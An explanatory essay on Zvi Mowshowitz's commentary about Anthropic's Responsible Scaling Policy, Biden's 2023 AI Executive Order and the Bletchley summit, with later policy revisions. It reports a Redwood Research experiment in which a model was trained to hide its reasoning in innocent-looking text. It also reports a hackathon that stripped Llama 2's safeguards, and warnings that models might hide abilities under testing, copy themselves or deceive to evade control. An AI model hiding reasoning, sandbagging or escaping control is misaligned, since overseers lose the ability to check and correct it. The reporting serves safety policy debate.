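# Zvi Mowshowitz on Anthropic's scaling policy, the US Executive Order on AI and the Bletchley summit, autumn 2023

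## The weekly roundups and the events of autumn 2023

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who publishes a long weekly digest of news about artificial intelligence (AI) and separate essays on larger events. Three such events took place within about six weeks in autumn 2023. On 19 September Anthropic, the AI company that makes the chatbot Claude, published a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary statement of the protections it would need before training or releasing more dangerous models. On 30 October US President Joe Biden signed an Executive Order on AI, which mostly asked government agencies for reports and also required some from developers of the largest models. On 1 and 2 November the British government hosted ministers, researchers and AI companies at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the wartime code-breaking site.

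In autumn 2023, Anthropic, President Biden and the governments at the Bletchley summit were each trying to settle what AI developers should have to do as their systems grew more capable. Mowshowitz wrote about each effort within days or weeks. Many of his readers shared his fear of the technology but disagreed about what would help.

### From card games to AI

Mowshowitz has no background in machine learning or law. *A kind of 'Magic'* (Hackett and Roberts, 2020), a profile for Fortune, describes him as a champion of the card game Magic: The Gathering who made his name by winning with cheap cards. Game companies invited him to test unreleased games, and several times he found a flaw that guaranteed a win. He played poker in casinos outside Denver, did work for the Las Vegas gambling industry that he would say only involved maths, worked at the trading firm Jane Street and ran MetaMed, a short-lived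 medical research company. The host of Think Like A Game Designer, a former Magic teammate, says he also worked in sports bookmaking and cryptocurrency trading. Most of these jobs reward putting odds on things quickly, and he does the same when he writes about AI.

His blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, began with essays on how to think clearly. In April 2020 he wrote a weekly post on Covid, then kept going, he recalls in his welcome post for new subscribers, *The Best of Don't Worry About the Vase* (2023, updated 2026). He considers himself part of the rationalist community, a loose movement that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays. Yudkowsky hoped that people who learned to reason well would reason well about AI. Mowshowitz does not consider himself part of effective altruism, a neighbouring movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

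The AI series started in February 2023, after Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The output of the chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, included threats against users, repeated claims to one user that the year was 2022, and declarations of love to a New York Times reporter. In *AI #1* Mowshowitz collected the examples, chose to say little about technical matters or remedies, and warned that he was an amateur. By the autumn he no longer limited his discussion of remedies, and the roundups had a regular section on regulation.

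Mowshowitz publishes his blog mainly on Substack and keeps a copy on WordPress. The posts also appear on LessWrong, the rationalists' forum, where readers argue with him in the comments.

### How a roundup works

AI #36 came out on 2 November 2023, three days after the Executive Order and on the second day of the summit, but it covers neither. Mowshowitz told readers at the top that the order already had its own posts and that he would leave the summit and the RSPs for later ones. By then he regularly moved subjects into separate posts when they grew too large for the roundup. AI #36 still had twenty headings without them.

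The sections begin with "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility", his phrase for everyday usefulness, and then the negative of that heading, for cases where the tools disappoint. He goes on to cover fakes, jobs, new products, regulation and arguments about rhetoric. Near the end he reaches the risk that AI kills everyone, and he closes with a few jokes. Most of the headings return every week, and *AI #14*, from around the start of June, opens with the same two. Others appear once, such as "Best Picture" in *AI #36*, which covers an Associated Press report that Biden, at Camp David, had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI and found more to worry about.

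Under each heading, Mowshowitz quotes somebody, usually from Twitter, and responds. Suhail, the founder of Playground AI, wrote that Nvidia's next chips would bring gains of 70 percent and that few people grasped how fast computing was improving. Mowshowitz replied that Suhail would see this as a reason to fight any cap on computing, but that he himself saw it as a reason to impose one urgently. That entry is short, while others run for pages.

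The roundups have limits as a source. Mowshowitz writes on his blog's information page that he publishes fast, cannot check everything and often corrects posts afterwards. He also condenses quotations and changes their paragraphing, usually without marking it, and tells readers to check the original where it matters. A quotation in a roundup is therefore good evidence of what someone argued but weaker evidence of their exact words. The selection is also skewed towards Twitter. In a comment under *AI #41*, he explained that many people read the roundups so that they don't have to follow Twitter. Another commenter replied that such readers may not know who the quoted people are or why their opinions count. A digest of opinion on Twitter can also give a distorted picture of what the people who write laws think.

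### His outlook

Mowshowitz wrote in the 2023 welcome post that people must solve a set of extremely hard problems with advanced AI, on the first try, or "we will all die". One of the problems is alignment, the task of getting an AI system to want what its makers intend. An item in AI #36 illustrates partly why he thinks it is so hard. Fabien Roger of the research group Redwood Research had fine-tuned ChatGPT to reason in a code in which each hidden line of reasoning corresponded to a harmless-looking sentence. The model did better with the coded reasoning than when it answered directly, and a reader could not see why. Roger cautioned that the researchers had taught the model the code, so they had not shown that ordinary training produces one, and that a simple defence, rewording the text, left almost no room for hidden messages. Mowshowitz argued more generally that if trainers punish a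 visible behaviour that gets results, they will probably get the same behaviour where they cannot see it. His worry is reasonable, but the experiment supports only the claim that an incentive for hidden reasoning exists.

He is also enthusiastic about AI. In the same roundup he advises people not to economise on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, because it costs almost nothing when a human will read the output. He is baffled that anybody can watch a computer paint a picture on request and complain that the moon is in the wrong place.

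He also dislikes most regulation. He runs Balsa Research, a small non-profit whose first aim is to repeal the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between American ports for American-built vessels. In one of his most popular essays, he argues that car-seat rules lead people to have fewer children. His interview with 80,000 Hours covered the Executive Order and the campaign for a pause, then the Jones Act, environmental review and housing. In *On the Executive Order*, he tells those who fear creeping regulation of AI that he would love to see the same energy on every other issue.

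These views are more consistent than they first appear. Mowshowitz thinks people should mostly be free to build, use and profit from AI if it is a tool like any other, but he wants limits on systems that might stop being tools. So he could ask for a cap on computing and, under the next heading, call a California AI bill "absurdly bad". The bill, AB-331, would have required anyone who used an automated tool for decisions about such things as jobs or housing to file a yearly assessment of its possible discriminatory effects. He read it as covering an ordinary spreadsheet. That seems too broad, since the text he quotes applies only to systems developed and marketed, or modified, specifically for such decisions. But his complaint that the bill required a lot of paperwork and addressed the wrong danger is typical of him.

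Mowshowitz was less convincing when he dismissed the charge that limits on AI would need an authoritarian state with "It wouldn't". A reader replied that this depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, and that in the worst case governments would need severe control over chips and research. The exchange ended in agreement that some versions of such a regime would be oppressive, while others would not be and would still do a lot of good.

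### Terms that recur

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but would not be one now.

Rules often pick out such models by the computing that went into training them, which engineers count in *FLOP*, floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. For a language model the total is roughly

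6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the fragments of words in its training text. For each token, each parameter costs about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out the correction. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The Executive Order's reporting rule starts at 10^26, about 120 times as much. This total is easy to confuse with a speed. A data centre that performs 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, a little under twelve days, to reach 10^26.

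An *evaluation* is a test of whether a model has a dangerous capability. In late October OpenAI announced a Preparedness team that would look at persuasion of individuals, cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help. Mowshowitz called the announcement "unadulterated good news" but added that measuring danger is no substitute for alignment.

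Anyone can download the trained parameters of an *open-weight model* (most people in 2023 said "open source") and retrain it. AI #36 reports on a hackathon at MIT where participants stripped the safeguards from Llama 2 for about $200, after which the model would explain how to make the 1918 flu virus. Removing safeguards is cheap because it only requires getting the model to comply, whereas the developer had to teach it to refuse some requests and not others. A critic whom Mowshowitz quotes objected that the model had only learned the contents of published papers. Mowshowitz answered that experts could always do this, and that the model lets non-experts do it too. His account includes no comparison with people who had the papers and a search engine, so it does not show how many more people could do it with the model.

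*Catastrophic risk* means very large harm, such as thousands of deaths. *Existential risk* means human extinction, or a permanent loss of control over the future. In estimates that appear in AI #36, the researcher Andrew Critch put the chance of extinction at 85 percent across six routes. He gave the largest share, 30 percent, to cases where no single group is mainly responsible. Mowshowitz thought the routes overlapped. For example, a laboratory that builds a fatal system because a rival was about to do so could fall under more than one.

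### The camps

Julian Hazell, who supports strong regulation, asked two questions in a post that Mowshowitz quoted that week. Will the frontier models of the near future be powerful enough to change the world radically? If so, will they do what people want by default? Someone who answers no to the first has little reason to treat AI differently from other software, and someone who answers yes to both can look forward to it. The people who wanted limits thought the answer to the first was probably yes and the answer to the second was no or unknown.

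Some of them wanted to pause the training of more capable models. An open letter in March 2023 had asked for a six-month pause, while Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite one everywhere. Others wanted conditional limits, under which developers continue until an evaluation shows a dangerous capability, then stop until the matching protections are ready. Anthropic's policy followed this pattern. Conditional limits appeal to people who disagree about how close the danger is, because they can still agree on what to do when it arrives. But this approach depends heavily on the tests, and supporters of a pause suspected that it gave companies a respectable reason to continue.

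The opponents of limits had less in common. The economist Tyler Cowen told Congress in a Bloomberg column to hold off on any regulation until the technology had matured and America could see whether it had kept its lead over China. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, attacked the order in *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* as a pessimistic political answer to unknown technical problems. He also called it regulatory capture, in which rules end up protecting the big firms they regulate. Developers of open-weight models feared this too. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the summit, discussed this fear and replied that some challengers to the big firms were also asking for rules.

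Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was an online movement that regarded faster technological progress as good in itself and attempts to slow AI as the real threat. It grew that autumn alongside the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described a middle position from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who held that AI might be an exception to the rule that technology helps people, but preferred defensive inventions to government control. Aravind Srinivas, head of the search company Perplexity, was blunter. He asked his followers to imagine explaining the 6 in the FLOP formula to Vice President Kamala Harris, and wasting time on that "instead of actually building AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of what people can). Mowshowitz was delighted, and answered that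 slowing that rush was the whole point of those parts of the order.

The two camps' views overlapped more than their labels suggested. Daniel Faggella, who had talked to people on both sides, reported that very few of those worried about AI wanted humans to remain dominant forever, and that very few accelerationists had thought much about a future without humans. He found that most e/acc supporters pictured happy humans living among godlike machines, a vision Mowshowitz considered incoherent.

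In *Reactions to the Executive Order*, Mowshowitz used a simpler division. He split people into the worried, whom he found measured, and the unworried, many of whom he found "unhinged". This division favours the worried, the group he belonged to, and it groups Cowen's column with Srinivas's joke. His call for a cap on computing put him towards the strict end of the worried, though he would praise a partial measure if nobody presented it as a full one.

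### The sequence of events

| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September | Anthropic publishes its RSP |
| 21 September | AI #30, the first roundup after the policy |
| 24–27 October | Paul Christiano, Siméon Campos and Holden Karnofsky post competing arguments about RSPs on LessWrong |
| 26 October | AI #35, with the subtitle "Responsible Scaling Policies"; the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, gives a speech on AI |
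| 30 October | Biden signs the Executive Order |
| 31 October | Mowshowitz spends Halloween reading it; both of his posts on it are out by 2 November |
| 1–2 November | The Bletchley summit |
| 2 November | AI #36 |
| Following days | Mowshowitz publishes his post on the summit |

The Columbia Journalism Review called the last week a big one for AI regulation, "or at least, the idea of it". Mowshowitz thought the timing was unfortunate, and wrote in *On the UK Summit* that many people felt the executive order had somewhat overshadowed the summit.

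His attention to the three events was uneven. He read the order in full within a day of its signing. The RSP had been public for six weeks by then, and he had published AI #31 to #34 between 28 September and 19 October, but he admitted in AI #36 that he had only touched on the policy and had not analysed it closely enough. In the summit post he promised an essay on the companies' policies for the following week. The essay was out by 13 December, when he recommended it in the first edition of his welcome post to readers who wanted to go deep.

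## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the dispute over it

ARC Evals (now METR), a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, came up with the idea of an RSP and set it out in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Anthropic (2023) credited ARC Evals and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with the framework behind version 1.0 of its own policy, the first RSP that any company published.

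### How version 1.0 worked

Anthropic limited the policy to catastrophic risks, which it defined as harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The policy did not cover wider social changes in which AI plays an indirect part. Anthropic expected catastrophes to come either from people who misuse a model or from models that act and copy themselves against their makers' intentions.

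The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely copied from the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs.

| Level | What the model can do | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe (a chess program, for example) | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous knowledge, but is too unreliable or adds too little to a search engine | Security against opportunistic thieves; training to refuse harmful requests |
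| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone | Security that should stop criminals and terrorists and make theft expensive for states; release only after expert testers fail to get seriously dangerous help |
| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 on autonomy if it succeeded at half of a listed set of tasks. It would also reach ASL-3 if it became dangerous after extra training that cost less than 1 percent of what the original training cost. A thief could remove a model's refusals for less than that, as the MIT hackathon with Llama 2 had shown, so training a model to refuse could not lower its level.

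Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined because nobody had built such a system, whereas the germs that require the top biosafety level already exist. It promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, and ASL-5 before training an ASL-4 model. Its early guesses at what would count as ASL-4 included a model that could survive and spread in the real world indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it.

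Anthropic would test a model every three months and each time its *effective compute* rose fourfold, even in the middle of training. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computing a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. A company that doubles both its computing and the efficiency of its methods quadruples its effective compute. The tests were meant to trigger early, with a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute.

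Suppose a model in training would become an ASL-3 danger at 150 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the tests should raise an alarm from 25 units onward. Anthropic tests the model at 10 units and finds nothing. At the next test, at 40 units, the model gives alarmingly good help with a biological weapon. It is past the 25-unit threshold but still far below 150. In the worst case, one test would fall just under 25 units and the next just under 100, which still leaves a 1.5-fold margin before 150.

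If the ASL-3 security is ready, Anthropic puts it in place and continues training. If not, training stops while staff assess how dangerous the model is. If they decide that the tests were triggered much too early, they write better ones and amend the policy before resuming. If the model is close to the ASL-3 threshold, training stays paused until the security is ready, and Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford the pause. If the model has already crossed the threshold, staff immediately lock down its trained parameters, and senior managers decide whether to delete them. A finished model needs a further check before release, in which specialists spend many dozens of hours on each subject trying to get dangerous help from it.

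Anthropic had two ways to relax the policy's limits. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, as long as Anthropic published the change before acting on it. Anthropic could also loosen the limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe.

### Mowshowitz's first verdicts

Mowshowitz briefly covered the policy in AI #30, two days after it came out. He thought ASL-3 set the right threshold under any reasonable meaning of "catastrophic", so long as everyone understood that no patch could fix a model that had crossed it. He guessed that a "4.5-level" model, half a generation beyond GPT-4, would mostly fall short of ASL-3 and that a "5-level" one would mostly reach it. He complained that Anthropic had put off many of the most important questions. He considered ASL-4 a fair stand-in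 for systems that would be a horrible idea to build without knowing exactly what one was doing, but nobody had written the standards for it.

Anthropic had a decent excuse for the delay, since a detailed rule for an unknown AI system would probably be a bad rule. But waiting meant that the company would write its strictest standards just when it had the most to lose from them.

By AI #35, on 26 October, RSPs had become the subject of a large argument on LessWrong. Mowshowitz wrote that they would help make scaling responsible, but would not be enough by themselves or in their current versions. They could lay the groundwork for real limits, or they could turn into safetywashing and make it look respectable to carry on at speed. He agreed with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, that the policies on offer were better than nothing and far from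 complete. He considered them at best IOUs for a responsible policy, and although he preferred acknowledged debts to unacknowledged ones, he wrote that "they remain unpaid".

### The case for RSPs

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, welcomed the campaign for a pause but complained in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that it had no coherent policy. Anyone who wants a pause presumably has some idea of what should end it, and Hubinger proposed writing that condition into an RSP. He thought Anthropic's existing safeguards gave people something definite to improve, though he did not think they were enough to prevent an existential catastrophe.

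Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) argued that even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's creates urgency about protections and makes a pause more likely if they come too slowly. Christiano wrote that a very good RSP, properly carried out, might cut the risk tenfold, because dangerous abilities would probably become evident before anything catastrophic happened. One commenter found the figure wild, since so much depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. If it is very hard, a developer can pass every test it knows how to write and still fail. Christiano did not regard voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation, partly because some developers would not adopt them.

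Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said that the world would pause now if it were up to him, but he was less sure that a partial pause would be good. He supported RSPs as a compromise with people who did not share his fears. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and through her had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. That is a good reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't affect whether a compromise was the best option available.

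### The case against

Soares objected that anyone who thinks they are playing Russian roulette with the Earth should stop, even if they have a schedule for inspecting the gun. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* (2023), he reviewed the policies that companies had sent to the British government and found none close to adequate, but some importantly better than others.

Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture, was angrier. He and his colleague Gabriel Alfour accused Christiano of keeping quiet about stopping AI while companies used his idea to "safety-wash" scaling. They argued that people who believed a saner world would stop AI could write that down, and that those who hid this belief were lying. Mowshowitz disagreed, writing in AI #35 that hiding a belief, or even misleading someone, is not the same as lying, and that a person who sometimes keeps quiet can still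 be trustworthy. But he still opposed hiding beliefs, misleading people and lying. He thought it was self-defeating for the main laboratories and organisations to keep calling for reasonableness and to label as "extreme" anything that might prevent human extinction. If everyone trims their views to what seems acceptable, he argued, nobody can find out what others think or what needs doing.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disliked the name "responsible scaling policy". In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a dialogue with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, he worried about people redefining terms to suit large institutions. He also suspected a motte-and-bailey, which means defending a modest claim when challenged and returning to the ambitious one afterwards. The name assumes that scaling can be responsible, which is the point in dispute. Siméon Campos, in *Responsible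 Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), objected to the substance as well. He argued that the framework lacked the basics of risk management used in other industries and let companies oversell what they had done, so that by default it would do more harm than good.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argued in *Taking control* (2023) that companies' voluntary commitments, however well written, were "inappropriate and insufficient" for a danger of extinction. They called for a global cap on computing power and a multinational consortium to put advanced AI under democratic oversight. Unlike an RSP, their plan would bind developers that made no commitments, but it required more agreement between governments than existed.

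Mowshowitz published his promised full analysis, *On 'Responsible Scaling Policies' (RSPs)*, on 5 December, more than five weeks after most of these posts. LessWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policies* page (2023) lists it as a 37-minute read. He put the policies' name in quotation marks in the title, distancing himself from it as Habryka and Greenblatt had. He continued to treat the policies as unfinished work that could improve. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, he wrote in *AI #86* (2024) that much remained to be done but called the revision "a clear step forward".

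### Would the tests give warning in time?

Much of this argument depended on facts nobody had in 2023, such as whether tests could catch a dangerous ability early. Christiano expected them to. Anthropic was more cautious in version 1.0 of the policy, where it admitted that nobody could put a true upper limit on what a model can do, and that an ASL-4 model might notice a test and hide its abilities.

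After the first year, Anthropic found that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold safety buffer, according to its log of changes to the policy (2026). Its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence, so it had relied on rough estimates. Some tests had also left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

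In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had passed the capability threshold requiring them, though it had not established this. The model came out after OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and before GPT-5, so Mowshowitz's guess in AI #30 was good.

The warning came early enough for Anthropic to act on it, which counts in Christiano's favour. But the tests became harder to interpret as the models improved, and a threshold is much less useful when people have to debate whether a model has crossed it. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but conceded that this judgement was more subjective than it would have liked.

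### Would a company really stop?

Habryka doubted in 2023 that the policy would ever stop Anthropic from continuing when it wanted to. He granted that some of the promises were expensive, but thought the company could work through its list of security measures and go ahead. A defender replied that the policy was meant to work this way, because the threat of a pause pushes a developer to get its protections ready early enough that it never has to pause.

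The threat did some good, in that Anthropic built the ASL-3 protections, which include automated filters for dangerous requests and tighter security around the model's parameters. Anthropic also changed the standard eight days before the Opus 4 release, amending a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. It called the revision minor.

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it could not commit on its own to the industry-wide measures. It argued that if one developer paused while careless ones pressed on, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone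 for us to stop training AI models".

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models powerful enough to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no rival is close to such a model, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay to match its rivals' precautions if all the relevant rivals have strong ones. The policy no longer includes fixed lists of protections for future safety levels. Developers should instead make a "strong argument" that the risk is under control.

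Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who write for the research centre GovAI, describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) how Anthropic widened the exceptions to its commitments. The first version had the emergency clause about a reckless actor and imminent catastrophe. The second allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a rival was about to cross one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Under the third, Anthropic starts with the lower level of protection and raises it if others do or if it is clearly ahead. They disliked the update at first and then warmed to it. Anthropic had lowered none of the protections already in place, and it had added regular public reports on risk, which also cover some models used only inside the company. Williams and Freund also thought it better to drop a promise openly than to keep one that the company would not honour.

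Mowshowitz agreed with that last point but was still furious. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on in making important decisions. He published it on 1 April and said the joke was only on those who had believed the earlier versions. "The experiment is over," he concluded, meaning the experiment in voluntary self-government. He wanted Anthropic to lose trust and to stop using the word "committed" for things it merely intended, but he did not want it to pause just because it had once said it would.

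People disagreed about how firm the promise had been. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger had answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read it. Habryka recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company. Hubinger later said he had only meant that the policy stated the conditions, not that they would never change. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded that he and colleagues had made the promises sound firmer than they were. Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic and led the rewrite of the policy, accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company was responsible for the impression, though it had always kept the right to revise the policy.

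The sceptics of 2023 were right to doubt Anthropic's promise to pause. Version 1.0 of the policy made the company work harder on protections, but Anthropic dropped that promise when it faced pausing alone. Habryka had set up a prediction market on whether the commitments would ever force a pause, and by April 2026 it stood near zero. A commenter pointed out that Mowshowitz had bet on "no".

In a follow-up post, *Dive Into The Details*, Mowshowitz judged version 3.0 as if it were a new policy. He liked the new category for AI systems that might sabotage a company's own work. But he objected that Anthropic would decide for itself whether its argument was strong, and that a company can always convince itself if enough depends on it. He also noticed that the table of promises about rivals left out the most likely situation, a strong competitor with weaker precautions. Anthropic has since clarified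 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

### Do voluntary policies help or delay the law?

Supporters of RSPs hoped that governments would turn them into rules once companies had shown that they worked, while opponents feared that the policies would make governments complacent. METR seems to have grown more cautious. *ARC Evals: Responsible Scaling Policies*, a copy of its proposal that a reader posted in September 2023, describes RSPs as "one of the most promising paths forward". METR's own page now has a warning in the same place that voluntary commitments will be insufficient.

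The supporters got part of what they wanted. Williams and Freund report that eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, which then served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Thomas admitted that the larger aim had failed. No government had adopted the central rule, under which a given ability triggers a given protection or a halt. He blamed changing politics, limited uptake by other companies and the difficulty of setting precise thresholds years ahead. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh suspected that the policy had also done harm, because Anthropic had used it to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to stricter regulation. The size of any such harm is a guess, since nobody can know what would have happened in 2023 without RSPs.

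Williams and Freund argued that if Anthropic cannot stop alone because its rivals will not, then by its own logic it should be pushing for laws that bind everyone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved a good way towards this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The essay outlined legislation for the leading developers with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, so Miotti and Wasil would find the plan too weak, but it would take the final decision on risky training away from the company that would lose by stopping.

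*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Mowshowitz had raised a different problem in April. He did not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge their own safety arguments, but he also saw that a government with an arbitrary veto over new models could use it as limitless leverage over the companies. He wanted concrete rules until there was a judge that people could trust.

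## The Executive Order: what it required and who objected

Unlike an RSP, which binds only the company that writes it, Biden's Executive Order applied to any company that trained a large enough model. But it only required them to provide information and left them free to train and release what they liked. Mowshowitz read the whole order, a little under 20,000 words, and concluded in *On the Executive Order* that "a lot of government employees will be writing a lot of reports", and that others would then write reports about those.

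The Commerce Department, for example, had 270 days to start work on guidance for testing AI systems' dangerous abilities. Mowshowitz found that delay unfortunate but not unreasonable. He treated the reports as groundwork for later rules, since they showed which dangers worried the government and which agencies might handle them.

Mowshowitz thought two parts of the order would have more immediate effects. One directed departments to streamline visas for AI experts. He wanted the same for every skilled field, even though bringing AI talent to America would probably speed up the technology. The other directed agencies that fund life science to make screening of custom DNA orders a condition of their grants, to make it harder for an attacker to buy the DNA for a dangerous pathogen. He called this the closest thing to a restriction in the document. He hoped accelerationists would support it too,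 because it would be worth doing even if nobody ever built another AI system.

### Who had to report, and what

Mowshowitz considered section 4.2 the most important part of the order. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from the private sector. The full text is in the Federal Register (2023).

Companies developing a *dual-use foundation model*, or showing an intent to, had to describe their training plans and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers. They had to state who held the model's parameters and how they guarded them. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the government's standards institute wrote guidance for these tests, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing real or virtual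 events, and on a model's ability to copy itself.

Any person or organization that acquired or owned a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Under the order, the Commerce Department also had to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train very large models.

Commerce could set its own thresholds and change them later. Until it did, these applied:

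| What the rule covered | Interim threshold | Quantity measured |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations | Total computing used in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations | Total computing used in training |
| Clusters in a single data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | 10^20 operations per second | Greatest possible speed |

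The first two thresholds measure the total computation used in training, and the third measures a cluster's speed. At full speed, a cluster at the third threshold could train a model using 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, and at 40 percent of it, training would take 29 days. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, took about 3.14 × 10^23 operations, which the cluster could do in 52 minutes at full speed.

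Lennart Heim, who studies the role of computing in AI policy, estimated that a cluster would need roughly 50,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, to reach the threshold. That implies about 2 × 10^15 operations per second for each chip. He added that 25,000 would be enough if sparse operations were counted, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. The order did not specify which way to count, so a company could halve its cluster's official speed by leaving sparse operations out.

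People who discussed the order often confused these quantities. One critic described 10^26 operations as "0.1 exaflops". A reader of Don't Worry About the Vase pointed out that this was off by a factor of a billion, since "exa" means 10^18. Another commentator thought the 10^23 figure was a limit on whole-number arithmetic, when it was the limit for biological models.

Probably no existing model had passed 10^26. Nabeel Qureshi, a technology writer, put GPT-4 at about 10^25, possibly as high as 10^26. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, and a training run the size of GPT-3's would have crossed it if the data had been mostly DNA. Katie Link, who worked on medical AI at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, worried about the effect on biological research and argued that the hard part of making a bioweapon is the laboratory work. Mowshowitz expected registration to make little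 difference to researchers and did not mind if Google had to register its next protein model.

### Definitions and omissions

Mowshowitz thought the order was mostly competent, but called its definition of AI "terrible". The definition covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". He asked whether a system that set its own objectives would fall outside it, and whether an automatic toilet flusher would count. He had GPT-4 write an alternative, which he graded higher. GPT-4's version allowed for learned objectives and excluded systems that only follow preprogrammed rules, which dealt with both of his examples.

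But the definition mattered less than he feared, at least for companies, because the reporting rule's threshold of 10^26 training operations would have excluded a toilet flusher. The order's drafters also had a reason to keep the wording, since they had taken it from an existing statute. He hoped somebody would fix it, but Commerce used the same definition when it proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024).

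He liked the definition of a dual-use foundation model much better. Such a model had to be trained on broad data, work in many contexts and have at least tens of billions of parameters. It also had to be very good, or easily modified to become very good, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. Adding safeguards for users did not exempt a model. Mowshowitz especially approved of the phrase about easy modification, which fits what people had already done to Llama 2.

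His one real complaint was about the minimum size. He read "tens of billions" of parameters as at least 20 billion and joked that developers would start building models with 19 billion. This trick would have been pointless under the interim threshold of 10^26 operations, because by the usual formula a model of that size would need about 880 trillion tokens of text to reach it, and Llama 2 had used 2 trillion. His underlying point was still good, because a small model that turned out to be dangerous would have fallen below both limits.

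Mowshowitz regretted that the order's statement of purpose mentioned threats to national security but not existential risk. The order did address that risk without naming it, in the clause about evading human control and in the request for test results on self-copying. He also noticed that the order never mentioned liability for harm or licences for developers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who favour openness in AI, were relieved that it left out licences and thought the order was good news on balance.

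### Should the rules cover uses instead of computing?

In *Reactions to the Executive Order*, Mowshowitz answered dozens of critics one by one. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, called the fact sheet a good start that did not go far enough. Most of the others he quoted thought the order went too far or aimed at the wrong thing.

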